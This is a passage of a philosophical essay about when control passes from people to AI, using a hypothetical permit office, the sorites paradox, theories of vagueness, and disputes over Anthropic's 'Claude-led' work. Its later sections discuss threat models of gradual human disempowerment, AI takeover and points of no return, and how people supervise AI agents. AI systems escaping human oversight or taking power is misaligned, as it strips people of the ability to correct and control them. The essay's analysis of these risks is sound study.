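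The two courts were judging different facts. The ICTY considered relations in 1992, and the International Court of Justice considered those in July 1995, which it thought were somewhat weaker. But the courts clearly disagreed about the tests, and each of the first three responses has a counterpart in their reasoning.

The International Court of Justice partly took the view that different questions need different tests. It said that overall control may well be suitable for deciding whether a war is international, but that logic does not require the same test for deciding whether a state is responsible. The courts also disagreed about whether these were two questions or one. The ICTY had said that the conditions must logically be the same, because both issues depend on whether someone acts on behalf of the state.

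Separating the questions can't remove the whole disagreement, because the ICTY had presented overall control as a test for state responsibility as well. On that question, both courts thought one test was right and the other wrong.

The International Court of Justice also found that Yugoslavia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide, even though its relationship with the Bosnian Serbs was too weak to make it responsible for the genocide itself. This finding did not require effective control, only that Yugoslavia had strong influence over the Bosnian Serbs and the means to act, and had done nothing.

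A judge of the International Court of Justice argued, in an opinion attached to the judgment, that the overall control test is more appropriate when a state and an armed group share the aim of committing international crimes. This argument resembles the view that the right test depends on context.

Both courts relied mainly on reasons for adopting a legal rule, rather than on the meaning of "control". The ICTY cited the aim of stopping states from evading responsibility, and gave decisive weight to earlier decisions and state practice. The International Court of Justice cited its own earlier judgments and the principle that states answer only for their own conduct. These reasons would not show an engineer or an auditor which test to use.

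A similar dispute could easily arise over the permit office. Suppose a law says that a person must control every permit decision, and an applicant challenges a refusal. The office points out that the official signed it, and the applicant replies that the AI chose what the official read. If the law exists so that applicants always have someone who can reverse a decision, the better test is who has the final say. If it exists to protect them from mistakes that nobody in the office could notice, the better test is who selects the facts the official sees.

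The law might have both aims. Someone who believes in one right test would then say the judges still have to discover whether the official controlled the decision. Someone who thinks control is indeterminate here would say there is no answer until the judges create one by ruling. The legislators could have avoided the problem by requiring an official to read the whole file before refusing an application.

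## Is there a point at which control passes from people to AI?

Lawmakers could prevent conflicts between tests of control by choosing a single test for all permit offices, but that test might still give no clear answer for some offices. A series of offices that differ only in a single number shows why.

Imagine 501 offices that each decide 1,000 permits with the same AI system. In every office, 500 of the AI's recommendations go against what the official wants for the town. The official in Office 500 spots all 500 and overrules them. The official in Office 499 overrules 499, and so on down to Office 0, where the official signs whatever the AI recommends.

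Under this test, an official controls the permits if he or she catches enough of the unwanted recommendations. The official in Office 500 is in control because he or she gets the intended result every time, while the official in Office 0 changes nothing and so is not in control. Because the AI is the same in every office, each time an official fails to overrule an unwanted recommendation, a permit goes against that official's aims.

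### The sorites paradox for "in control"

Now consider this argument:

- The official in Office 500 is in control.
- If the official in Office 500 is in control, so is the official in Office 499.
- If the official in Office 499 is in control, so is the official in Office 498.
- The premises continue in this way down to the last one: if the official in Office 1 is in control, so is the official in Office 0.
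- Therefore, the official in Office 0 is in control.

The test makes the first premise true. The 500 "if" premises are hard to deny, because one permit in 1,000 seems too small a difference to decide whether someone is in control. Every step infers "B" from "A" and "if A, then B", yet the conclusion is false.

This is a version of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces it to Eubulides, a 4th-century BC philosopher who probably asked how many grains make a heap. The argument also works in reverse. The official in Office 0 is not in control, and one more overruling can't change that, so after 500 such steps, the official in Office 500 isn't in control either.

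The obvious response is that a single overruling does make the difference somewhere along the row. There must then be a last office whose official is in control, right next to one whose official is not, and most people find this just as hard to believe. An auditor who walks along the row and has to answer "yes" or "no" at every door faces the same problem. They must either treat two nearly identical offices differently or still be answering "yes" at Office 0.

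A few philosophers have accepted the argument. In 1979 Peter Unger concluded that vague words such as "heap" apply to nothing. Applied to "in control", this would mean that nobody has ever been in control of anything. Most philosophers think the argument is flawed, but they disagree about what the flaw is.

### A sharp line that nobody can find

Epistemicists accept that there is a last office whose official is in control. Perhaps the official in Office 213 is in control and the official in Office 212 is not. One of the "if" premises is then false, and ordinary logic needs no changes.

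Timothy Williamson, a leading epistemicist, explains why nobody could find the line. What a word means depends on how people use it, so if people had used "in control" slightly differently, the line might have fallen at Office 214. An auditor who believed that the official in Office 213 was in control would be right only by luck, so the belief would not be knowledge. We can know that an official is in control only if officials with slightly fewer overrulings are in control too.

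The drawback is having to believe that the line exists. As Dougherty (2013) notes in *Vague Value*, many people find it incredible that messy habits of speech could fix anything so precise. He adds that the objection doesn't apply to words for natural kinds. Speakers may use "orangutan" loosely, but if a real biological kind roughly matches their usage, it could supply the precise boundary that their usage doesn't. "In control" could avoid the objection in the same way if something about the offices themselves changed abruptly at one point in this series, but nothing does.

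Williamson also has to explain offices where speakers seem equally ready to say "in control" and "not in control". He suggests that a statement is false unless something makes it true, so it is false when usage is evenly balanced. "The AI is in control" might then be false of the same office for the same reason.

### True on every sharpening

Supervaluationists, following a 1975 paper by Kit Fine, think that people have never decided exactly what "in control" means. There are many admissible ways to make it precise, or sharpenings. A statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. Suppose the admissible cut-offs run from 100 overrulings to 300. Three of them give these results:

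| In control means at least | Office 350 | Office 200 | Office 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 overrulings | Yes | Yes | No |
| 200 overrulings | Yes | Yes | No |
| 300 overrulings | Yes | No | No |

So it is true that the official in Office 350 is in control and false that the official in Office 50 is. For Office 200, the claim is neither true nor false. It is still true that if the official in Office 200 is in control, so is the official in Office 201, because this holds wherever we put the cut-off.

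This theory has an answer to the paradox. Every sharpening has a last office in control, so it is true that a single overruling makes the difference somewhere. But which office is last varies between sharpenings, so it is not true of any particular office that it is the last.

The drawback of supervaluationism is that "there is a last office in control" can be true even though it is not true of any particular office that it is the last. Similarly, "the official in Office 200 is in control or is not" is true, but neither "the official is in control" nor "the official is not in control" is true. Supervaluationists reply that a sharp boundary would require a particular office to be the last one, and they deny that there is such an office. Critics suspect that supervaluationists are asserting a boundary and then denying it.

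### Degrees of truth

Other philosophers think truth itself comes in degrees. Nicholas Smith (2008) defends such a theory, partly because it fits the way baldness varies. If John is balder than Jo, "John is bald" can be truer than "Jo is bald".

Suppose "the official is in control" is completely true of Office 500, 0.8 true of Office 400, 0.5 true of Office 250, and completely false of Office 0. On a standard rule, when the second half of an "if" statement is less true than the first, the whole statement falls short of complete truth by the difference. That difference is 0.002 between each office and the next, so each "if" premise is 0.998 true. People accept the premises because each one is almost completely true, and they fail to notice that 500 shortfalls of 0.002 add up to 1.

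This seems to explain well why the argument tempts people, but it has trouble with other statements. Under the usual rule, "A or B" is as true as its truer half, so "The official in Office 250 is in control or is not" is only half true, even though it sounds obviously true. The rules also make "The official is in control and is not" half true, when it sounds like a contradiction.

It is also hard to say why Office 400 should get 0.8 and not 0.79. Using numbers implies that we can rank any two such statements by how true they are, which is doubtful if some officials' control can't be compared. A degree of truth is different from a degree of control, since an official could have a precisely measured amount of control even if every statement were either true or false.

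### A line that moves with people's interests

Delia Graff Fara thought the line is sharp but depends on what matters to the speaker. Her example is someone choosing a cherry tree for the yard. If two trees are nearly the same height, finding out which is taller isn't worth the effort, so the buyer treats them as the same for present purposes. Likewise, an auditor comparing Office 213 with Office 212 has no reason to care about a difference of one permit, so either both officials count as in control or neither does. There is a line somewhere else in the row, but it shifts whenever the auditor compares the two offices on either side of it.

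On this account, each premise is true while someone is considering it, which explains why nobody can find the false one. Critics of such theories object that the paradox is about the offices and would arise even if nobody ever walked along the row. Fara's account also implies that "the official in Office 213 is in control" can go from true to false because an auditor's interests have changed, even though nothing in the office has changed. This is easier to accept for "tall enough for my yard" than for a claim about who has power.

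When tests of control conflicted earlier, purposes seemed relevant because they helped to choose between the tests. Fara's view would also require purposes to move the line between human and AI control within a single test.

### Indeterminacy in the world

The accounts so far trace vagueness to people's words, knowledge or interests. Barnes and Williams (2009), in *A theory of metaphysical indeterminacy*, argue that the world itself can be unsettled. They treat this as a basic feature of reality, as some philosophers treat the passing of time. They also keep ordinary logic, so when it is unsettled whether something is the case, either it is or it isn't, but nothing settles which.

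They mention a rough test for such cases, which is whether anything might still be unsettled if all our words were precise. The row of offices seems to fail this test. If we replace "in control" with "overrules at least 200 recommendations", nothing is unsettled, because we know every count. A better candidate is what an official would have decided if the office had never bought the AI. Even a complete and precise description of that alternative might not settle how the official would have voted on a particular house. If so, some difference-making tests could lack an answer for a reason unrelated to the word "control".

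Some philosophers say they can't understand how the world itself could be unsettled. Barnes and Williams reply that even young children can recognise that something is indefinite without a theory about the source of the indefiniteness. They only ask people to accept that the source might sometimes be the world. Eklund (2011) discusses this defence in *Being Metaphysically Unsettled* and, as Barnes and Williams acknowledge in *Response to Eklund*, found it unpersuasive. Eklund also insists on distinguishing indeterminacy from vagueness. A single undecided fact about the past could be indeterminate without belonging to any series of small steps.

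### Borderline cases of borderline cases

The supervaluationist example assumed that the admissible cut-offs run from exactly 100 to exactly 300, so the official in Office 300 is clearly in control, while the official in Office 299 is a borderline case. But one overruling seems too small to make this difference, just as it seemed too small to make the difference between having control and lacking it. We could therefore write a new sorites argument for "clearly in control".

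Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to twilight, which lies between day and night but has no clear beginning. An auditor who adds a "borderline" category to the usual "yes" and "no" has two lines to draw instead of one, and more categories would mean more lines. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury remarked that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". Degrees of truth may not help either, since there would be a sharp line at every degree.

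Some philosophers doubt that higher-order vagueness is real, pointing out that people never talk about a "borderline borderline case". Others reply that the phrase is confusing but meaningful, like "a million million".

### Numbers without a line

None of these theories gives an auditor a cut-off. A measure of control gives every office a number, but it doesn't give a cut-off either. On the same assumptions as in the original permit office, the information share falls from 1 in Office 500 to 0 in Office 0 without jumping at any point. The largest change between neighbouring offices, from Office 1 to Office 0, is about 0.011.

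We could say that an official is in control if the share is at least half, which puts the line at about Office 110. If we count overrulings instead, the halfway line moves to Office 250, even though both measures rank the offices in the same order. Anyone who prefers one of these lines needs a reason that the measures don't provide.

The two ends of the scale are less arbitrary places to draw the line, but they are not much use. An official who overrules one recommendation in 1,000 has a little control over the permits, and the official in Office 0 exercises none, but few people would say that a single overruling puts an official *in* control.

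### Is control vague in the way free will may be?

In *“Free Will” is Vague*, Amaya makes a two-step argument that could be adapted to control. Amaya first argues that free will comes in degrees, because the conditions for acting freely do. One condition is the ability to act otherwise, which is weaker in people with compulsive urges than in people with good self-control. Another is the capacity to respond to moral reasons, which some people have more of than others.

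The next step in the argument is that only stipulation could set a sharp boundary. Some conditions have a precise scale, but no point on it seems important enough to be the boundary. Suppose an action is free only if earlier events did not make it certain. It would be strange if someone were responsible for an action that had been 99% likely, but not for one that had been 100% likely. Other distinctions are important but don't have a precise scale. Responding to moral reasons is different from responding only to self-interest, but an agent must respond to moral reasons well enough, and nothing determines how well is enough.

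Amaya considers the objection that a condition can come in degrees even if the result does not. Applicants to a college can be more or less qualified, but nobody is more accepted than anyone else. Amaya replies that a college has a definite point of acceptance, while free will has at most a vague threshold. Adulthood might be similar to free will, since it is vague when someone becomes an adult even if all adults are equally adult. Free will would therefore be vague even if it didn't come in degrees, so the second step is the essential one.

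The first step carries over easily, since the conditions for control also come in degrees.

The second step also applies to the row of offices, where no point on the precise scale matters more than its neighbours. Some distinctions do matter, such as whether an official has the legal power to refuse a permit, but they don't mark a point where control passes, because every official in the row has that power.

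However, the second step can fail when the goal is specific enough. Suppose each unwanted recommendation would allow a house on the flood plain, and the town's pumps can keep the streets dry with up to 40 such houses but not with 41. An official who wants dry streets succeeds in every office down to Office 460 and fails in Office 459 and below. One overruling makes the difference here because of how the pumps work, not because of what "control" means. Free will may have no counterpart to this, since it is not usually tied to one external result. Real pumps would probably fail more gradually, but the example shows that we can't assume every question about control is vague.

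Amaya also uses vagueness to criticise arguments that move through a series of similar cases. The philosopher Derk Pereboom describes a man called Plum who decides to kill someone. In the first case, scientists manipulate Plum's brain. Later cases replace the scientists with a strict upbringing, and finally with ordinary causes that fully determine the decision. Pereboom finds no important difference between neighbouring cases and concludes that Plum is not free in any of them. Michael McKenna starts from the ordinary case and argues back towards the scientists. Amaya thinks both arguments rely on small steps across a vague boundary, which can lead from a truth to a falsehood. Pereboom denies that his does, because he thinks the cases don't differ at all in anything that matters to responsibility.

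People could argue by small steps to opposite conclusions about control. One person might point out that officials have always relied on clerks' summaries, argue that an AI summary is hardly different, and a shorter one hardly different again, and conclude that an official who signs files unread is in control. Another might start with the unread files, work back, and conclude that an official who uses any software has lost control. Neither conclusion follows, even if nobody can say which step went wrong.

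### Gradual disempowerment

The same questions arise for whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to seize power.

They first observe that these systems serve people fairly well at present, and give two reasons. First, people steer the systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. Second, the systems depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate.

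If AI systems do this work better or more cheaply, firms and governments that keep relying on people will fall behind those that don't. As these institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens.

They also argue that the economy, culture and the state may fail to keep each other in check. Companies that profit from AI can spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer need jobs to live, but they depend on the government, which no longer depends on them.

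Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they may struggle to get food or energy because AI systems outbid them. Either could happen through many small changes, and Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible" and might end in human extinction.

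Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". The word "meaningfully" makes this definition vague. If labour's share of American GDP fell from 60% to zero in 600 steps of a tenth of a percentage point, no single step would seem to be the one that disempowered people. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking several quantities, including AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of laws. These would show the direction of change but, as with the information share, none has a threshold that marks when people lose control. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of critical thresholds as an open research question.

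Sorites reasoning can also influence what people do. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington describes an unwelcome task that can always wait until tomorrow, because one more day never matters. A government could reason the same way about giving AI systems one more job. It could be right each time that the job made little difference, and still lose control by handing over many of them.

### Disempowered people or a few powerful ones?

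A critic can accept much of this argument and still doubt that *every* human being would lose influence. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners will receive the profits and decide how to spend them. Politicians could also win votes by promising to share the wealth. On this view, most people might lose power, but they would lose it to shareholders or dictators.

Kulveit and colleagues reply in part that AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee, and that some may in effect own themselves. They also cite an argument that owning capital does not guarantee power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy owned a great deal at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. This example shows that owners can lose power, but the entrepreneurs were people too, so it doesn't show that humans as a whole can lose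 it.

Part of this dispute is about what will happen, and evidence could settle it. Another part comes from the ambiguity of the word "people", and can be resolved by saying which people we mean. If a hundred shareholders direct the whole economy, some people control it, but humanity as a whole does not. A similar ambiguity arises in the end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, where one small coalition decides everything but may consist of people or of AIs.

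Some cases would remain unclear even then. For example, a series of shareholders could each own an AI-run company, with each having less control than the one before. The first chooses every investment. Others only choose among plans that the company's AI has prepared, or approve a single plan once a year. The last doesn't know what the company does and can't change it, but receives a large dividend. The first case is concentrated human power. The last shareholder is rich but controls little beyond how the dividend is spent. There seems to be no sharp line between these two cases where concentrated human power ends and disempowerment begins.

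### Tipping points

A society could also pass a point beyond which it can't recover, and that point need not depend on what "control" means. Suppose a permit office with at least 20 officials who can work without the AI trains enough newcomers to replace those who retire. An office with fewer trains too few and loses two of these officials a year, so one that starts with 19 will have none after ten years.

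The number 20 is a tipping point, which an auditor can discover by studying training and retirement but not by analysing the word "control". Control doesn't end at that point. An office with 19 skilled officials has almost as much control today as one with 20, and the two differ mainly in what will happen to them. Once the smaller office starts to decline, it may again be vague when its officials stop being in control.

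Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that people who plan their work around AI risk should care most about such points. On his view, the date that matters is the day they lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly, which could come years before any AI holds political power. He gives three examples:

- A company has built a superhuman AI system but has not released it. Nobody knows how to make it safe, and competitors will soon release their own.
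- Weaker AI systems are earning so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing their development.
- AI tools for persuasion have damaged public debate so badly that governments can no longer take the risk seriously.

In the first example, people might still run every government and company when the point of no return arrives. By an ordinary test of who makes the decisions, they would be in control. If control is the ability to reliably achieve goals, they would already have lost control over at least one outcome, namely whether AI takes over later. So reaching a point of no return can be a loss of control, but only over a particular future outcome.

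Kokotajlo acknowledges that influence might fade over several years and may already have started to. His definition also depends on what counts as a "significant" reduction in risk. If people's ability to reduce the risk fell steadily from 50% to 1%, there might be no particular day on which they lost that ability.

Another possible, more concrete threshold is "self-sufficient AI", which the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* as AI systems with enough robots, mines, factories and power plants to keep growing without any human labour, even if a plague killed everyone. Until then, people could in principle stop AI systems by refusing to work for them, but afterwards they would no longer have that leverage.

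Even so, self-sufficiency is not the same as control. Self-sufficient AI systems might still do what people tell them, and AI systems that needed human workers might control them through wages or threats, as a dictator controls the soldiers and farmers he needs.

### Can a tipping point replace the vague boundary?

Someone deciding when to act can largely rely on a tipping point instead of the boundary of "in control". The people running the office with 20 skilled officials need to know that losing even one would take it past the tipping point, but not whether those officials are in control or only nearly so. If a tipping point exists but nobody has found it, more research could help, whereas more research into the row of offices would not.

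This only works if a tipping point exists. A society might lose influence steadily and be able to regain it at any stage, though doing so would get steadily harder. Or there might be several tipping points, one for skills, another for the economy and another for the army, and people would have to decide which to treat as decisive.

Irreversibility can be vague as well. Suppose one office could restore human decision-making in a year for a million dollars, while others would need two years, three years, and so on up to a thousand. The first office could clearly reverse its decision and the last could not for any practical purpose, but no particular year seems to mark the boundary. The word "effectively" in "effectively irreversible" is vague in the same way. Extinction is a much clearer limit, but it comes too late to serve as a warning.

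We also can't tell who is in control now from whether an office has passed a tipping point. An office that is down to 19 skilled officials may still catch every unwanted recommendation this year, though it will lose control unless something changes. Another office might catch none, but have a full staff who could start checking again tomorrow, so it has kept the ability to control permits but isn't using it. An auditor can report these facts without deciding which office has passed the point where control ends.

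## How do people judge who was in charge of actual joint work?

An auditor can decline to say where control ends, but other people often judge who was in charge of a piece of work. Scientists argue about whether an AI made a discovery on its own, and companies publish figures for how much work their AI systems lead. These judgements may depend on what people know about the work, which test of control they have in mind, or how they handle unclear cases. Experiments can help separate these influences.

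### A factory task in the laboratory

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether the information share predicts how people behave and how responsible they feel. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality-control workers, accepting rectangles on a screen as intact or rejecting them as defective. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped, so the students couldn't be certain. A red or green square showed how an automatic classifier had judged the same item.

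The lengths of intact and defective items overlapped a lot for half the students, which made those students weak judges, and much less for the other half. Every student did 100 trials with a weak classifier that was right about 69% of the time and 100 with a strong one that was right about 87% of the time. Students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

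Douer and Meyer then compared the human share that an ideal decision-maker would have with the share in the students' actual choices:

| Student | Classifier | Ideal human share | Actual human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The large gap is in the second row. Weak students with a strong classifier should nearly always have followed it, but they often relied on their own judgment. Their contribution under the formula is therefore almost four times the ideal, although the extra contribution made their results worse. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the coloured square.

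After working with each classifier, the students rated several statements from 1 to 7. Their ratings correlated strongly with the model's predictions, so the students seem to have noticed roughly how much they were contributing. The correlation doesn't show that they got the amount right, because a rating of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage.

The statements also measured different things. One said that the student could have performed about as well without the system, which concerns how much difference the system made. Another said that a human aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". A student could agree with this for every classifier simply because the human clicks the button. A student could therefore consistently feel fully responsible and think the classifier had made most of the difference.

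The students learned after every trial whether they had been right, which gave them a good chance to find out how reliable the classifier was. A permit official may wait years to learn whether a house floods, so the official's sense of their own contribution could easily be less accurate than a student's.

### What an answer in the middle of the scale means

Psychologists often study judgements about causes by asking people how much they agree that one event caused another. Baron and colleagues mention two studies in which answers at the centre of the scale were about as common as answers at the ends. Some philosophers take such results as evidence that people think causation comes in degrees, arguing that people who thought it was all or nothing would use only the ends.

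Baron and colleagues reply that participants try to give a sensible answer to whatever question they get. Someone who thinks an event either was or wasn't a cause, but doesn't know which, might choose the middle of the scale to express doubt. If so, people should have little confidence in their middle answers and more in their extreme ones. O'Neill and colleagues found this pattern in 2022.

The finding weakens the case that people believe in degrees of causation, but it doesn't show that they reject them. Fullness comes in degrees, yet someone who judges by eye how full a glass is will probably be surest when it is empty or completely full, and less sure whether it is 50% or 60% full. Vagueness could also produce low confidence in the middle of the scale. A person who knows that the official in Office 250 overrules exactly 250 recommendations might still hesitate when choosing the midpoint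 for "the official is in control".

An experimenter could test these explanations by varying how much people know. Suppose one group learns only that the permit official usually follows the AI, while another group gets all the figures. If middle answers express doubt about the facts, the second group's answers should be closer to the ends of the scale. If the second group also gives middle answers but is more confident in them, its members are probably reporting a degree of control. If they give middle answers and are just as unsure as the first group, the case is probably borderline for them or they are torn between two tests.

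### The dispute over a "Claude-led" discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced that AI agents at its biology lab had found a strange pattern in the DNA of viruses. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. They found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called this "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on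 its own?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Irish Times, also covers the dispute. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

Much of this disagreement is about missing facts. Outsiders don't know exactly what instructions the agents received, or who picked this pattern out of everything the agents returned. Complete logs would show both. They wouldn't directly show what the agents would have found with less guidance, but Anthropic could estimate that by repeating the search with only a general instruction. It would have to use the same version of Claude, since a later version's training data might include news of the discovery.

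People who use different tests for who was in charge could still disagree after reading the logs. Suppose the logs showed that a biologist chose what kind of enzyme to look for, the agents did all the searching, and the biologist then chose the most promising of twenty candidates. The agents would have worked far more hours, almost 20,000 agent-hours if all of them ran the whole time, but the biologist would have set the goal and had the final say. Perhaps neither would have found the system without the other.

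In that case, the answer to "Who discovered it?" may be "both together". Baron and colleagues describe a view of this kind about causes, which they attribute to Kaiserman. If Bob and Alice surround a tree together, neither surrounds it alone. Likewise, perhaps neither Claude nor the biologist made the discovery alone.

The dispute could also arise partly because the case is borderline. We can imagine a series of instructions that starts with "look for anything unusual in these databases" and gets slightly more specific at each step, until the last one names the enzyme, the viruses and the stretch of DNA to examine. A search that follows the first instruction is "Claude-led" if any search is, and one that follows the last is not. Anthropic's instructions might fall in the middle, where it is unclear whether the search counts as Claude-led.

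Who found the system first is a separate question. If no information passed from Copenhagen to the search, Claude could have led a search that came second. If information did pass, the Copenhagen team helped produce the result, and any account of how much people guided it has to include people who never worked for Anthropic.

Judging by the public evidence, the main difficulty in deciding who led the search is that facts are missing. Mestre's suspicion and Anthropic's reply are both about what happened, so it would be premature to call the question unanswerable.

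### What it means that Claude "led" 26% of the work

Anthropic says Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own models did the rating. The 26% figure comes from the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also proposes ways to measure how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

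The levels match a scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and rated each one by how far current AI systems automate it:

| Level | Name | Division of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy, for example for looking something up |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, and a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
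| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task with little or no human involvement |

At level 4 a person still approves the output, so if control belongs to whoever has the final say, people control all of the work that Claude "led". The scale measures how much of a task people have handed over, which could be a lot even if they can take it back at any time.

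The headline figure depends heavily on the cut-off. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* gives the results for two others:

| Cut-off | Share of the work in August |
|---|---|
| Level 3 or higher | More than 90% |
| Level 4 or higher | 26% |
| Level 5 | None |

A writer could alarm readers by reporting only the first row or reassure them by reporting only the last. If the rows count the same tasks, more than 64% of the work was at level 3, one step below "leads". If the raters had been slightly more generous and moved a quarter of that work up one level, the 26% figure would have been at least 42%.

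Two careful raters could agree about every fact of the permit office and still put it at different levels. One might choose level 3 because the official decides each application, while the other might choose level 4 because the AI reads the file, selects the facts and drafts an answer for the official to approve. Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are quite subjective.

A cut-off can also make a change look larger than it is. Suppose that in both months 10% of the work was at level 2, and that the share at level 4 rose from 1% to 26% because tasks moved up from level 3. The share that Claude "led" would be 26 times as large, but the average rating would rise only from 2.91 to 3.16. (Even the average assumes the steps between levels are equal, which nobody has shown.) If much of the work had been at level 2 in February, the average would have risen more. Publishing the share at every level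 for both months would let readers see which happened.

AI models may be unreliable judges of AI models' work, but surveying staff has problems too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of model use, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk (METR, 2026). It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that earlier research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

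Anthropic could have people and models rate the same tasks independently and publish how often they agree, especially about levels 3 and 4. Close agreement would show that raters apply the scale consistently, but not that "leads" is the right word for level 4.

### Hours, decisions and supervision

No task reached level 5, but how reassuring that is depends on what counts as supervision. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents across the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Employees have responded by monitoring the agents' work and building tools that make it easier to see.

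An employee who reads a well-chosen sample of the agents' work and can stop them in time may keep a lot of control, while another may approve everything unread. A rater who counts any approval as supervision would put both employees at level 4, although the second case is hard to distinguish from level 5. So the absence of level 5 ratings is weak evidence about how much people could still change.

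The agents did about 86% of the work at Anthropic, measured in hours. This is consistent with the 26% from the ratings, partly because the hours cover the whole company and the ratings cover only AI research and development, but mainly because the two figures measure different things. For example, an agent can work for six hours on a task that a person planned in one hour.

Another Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), separates kinds of decisions instead of adding up hours. It covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 in which people used Claude to write software. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Together, these two results are more informative than a single verdict about who was in charge.

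The study also found that Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject, perhaps because experts know what they want and can ask for it precisely. If so, the people who had the most control over the result did a smaller share of the work, and a falling human share would not by itself be a sign that people were losing control.

Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports on research covering roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, more than half of which involved people delegating consequential tasks. This figure is also easy to overread, because "consequential" describes a task's stakes, not how much control the user gives up. Suppose three people ask Claude for help with a quarrel. One asks for a draft letter and rewrites it, another sends the draft without reading it, and the third asks whether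 to end the friendship and does whatever Claude recommends. All three may have delegated something consequential, but a scale of lost control would have to put them at different levels.

### When the judges have the data

Secrecy partly explains why outsiders disagree about Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

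However, METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it even with access to the data. They may have lacked some facts that no record contains, such as how fast the research would have gone without AI.

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed their early warning threshold already. So people can agree about how dangerous a system is and still be unsure whether it has crossed a threshold. More data would help if they can't measure the quantity well enough, but not if nobody has defined the threshold precisely.

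### What judgements are evidence of

The meaning of "control" depends on how people use the word, so their judgements are evidence about its meaning. Suppose a thousand people learn every fact about the permit office, and half say the official controls the permits while half say the AI does. If they keep their answers after hearing the other side, it becomes harder to believe that ordinary usage provides a single test for control. If 950 of them instead choose the official, the view that control is indeterminate in this case loses much of its support.

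An experimenter could also tell participants that two people disagree about the office, and ask whether one of them must be mistaken. Participants who say yes are treating one test as right. Others might say that the two people mean different things, or that there is no right answer. The experimenter would need to interpret these replies cautiously, because many participants will never have thought about the question and may make up a view on the spot.

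The wording of a question about control also matters, because people sometimes say that an official was in charge when they mean that the official should answer for what happened. Someone could think that an official who signed a file unread deserves all the blame precisely because the official gave up control. Unless the question rules out this sense of "in charge", the answers may reflect opinions about blame.

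An auditor couldn't learn from any of this how the permit office works. Even if all thousand people believed that the AI made no difference, removing it would still change 40 results. An official's own report is better evidence because the official was there. But the weak students in the factory task were also there, and they still gave too much weight to their own eyes.

The proportion of people who say an official is in control doesn't measure how much control the official has, either. If 70% say that the official in Office 300 is in control, it doesn't follow that this official has 70% of the control, or that the claim is 0.7 true. The 70% might all put the cut-off a little below 300, while the rest put it a little above.

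## What does a forced yes-or-no answer do to the assessment of an outcome?

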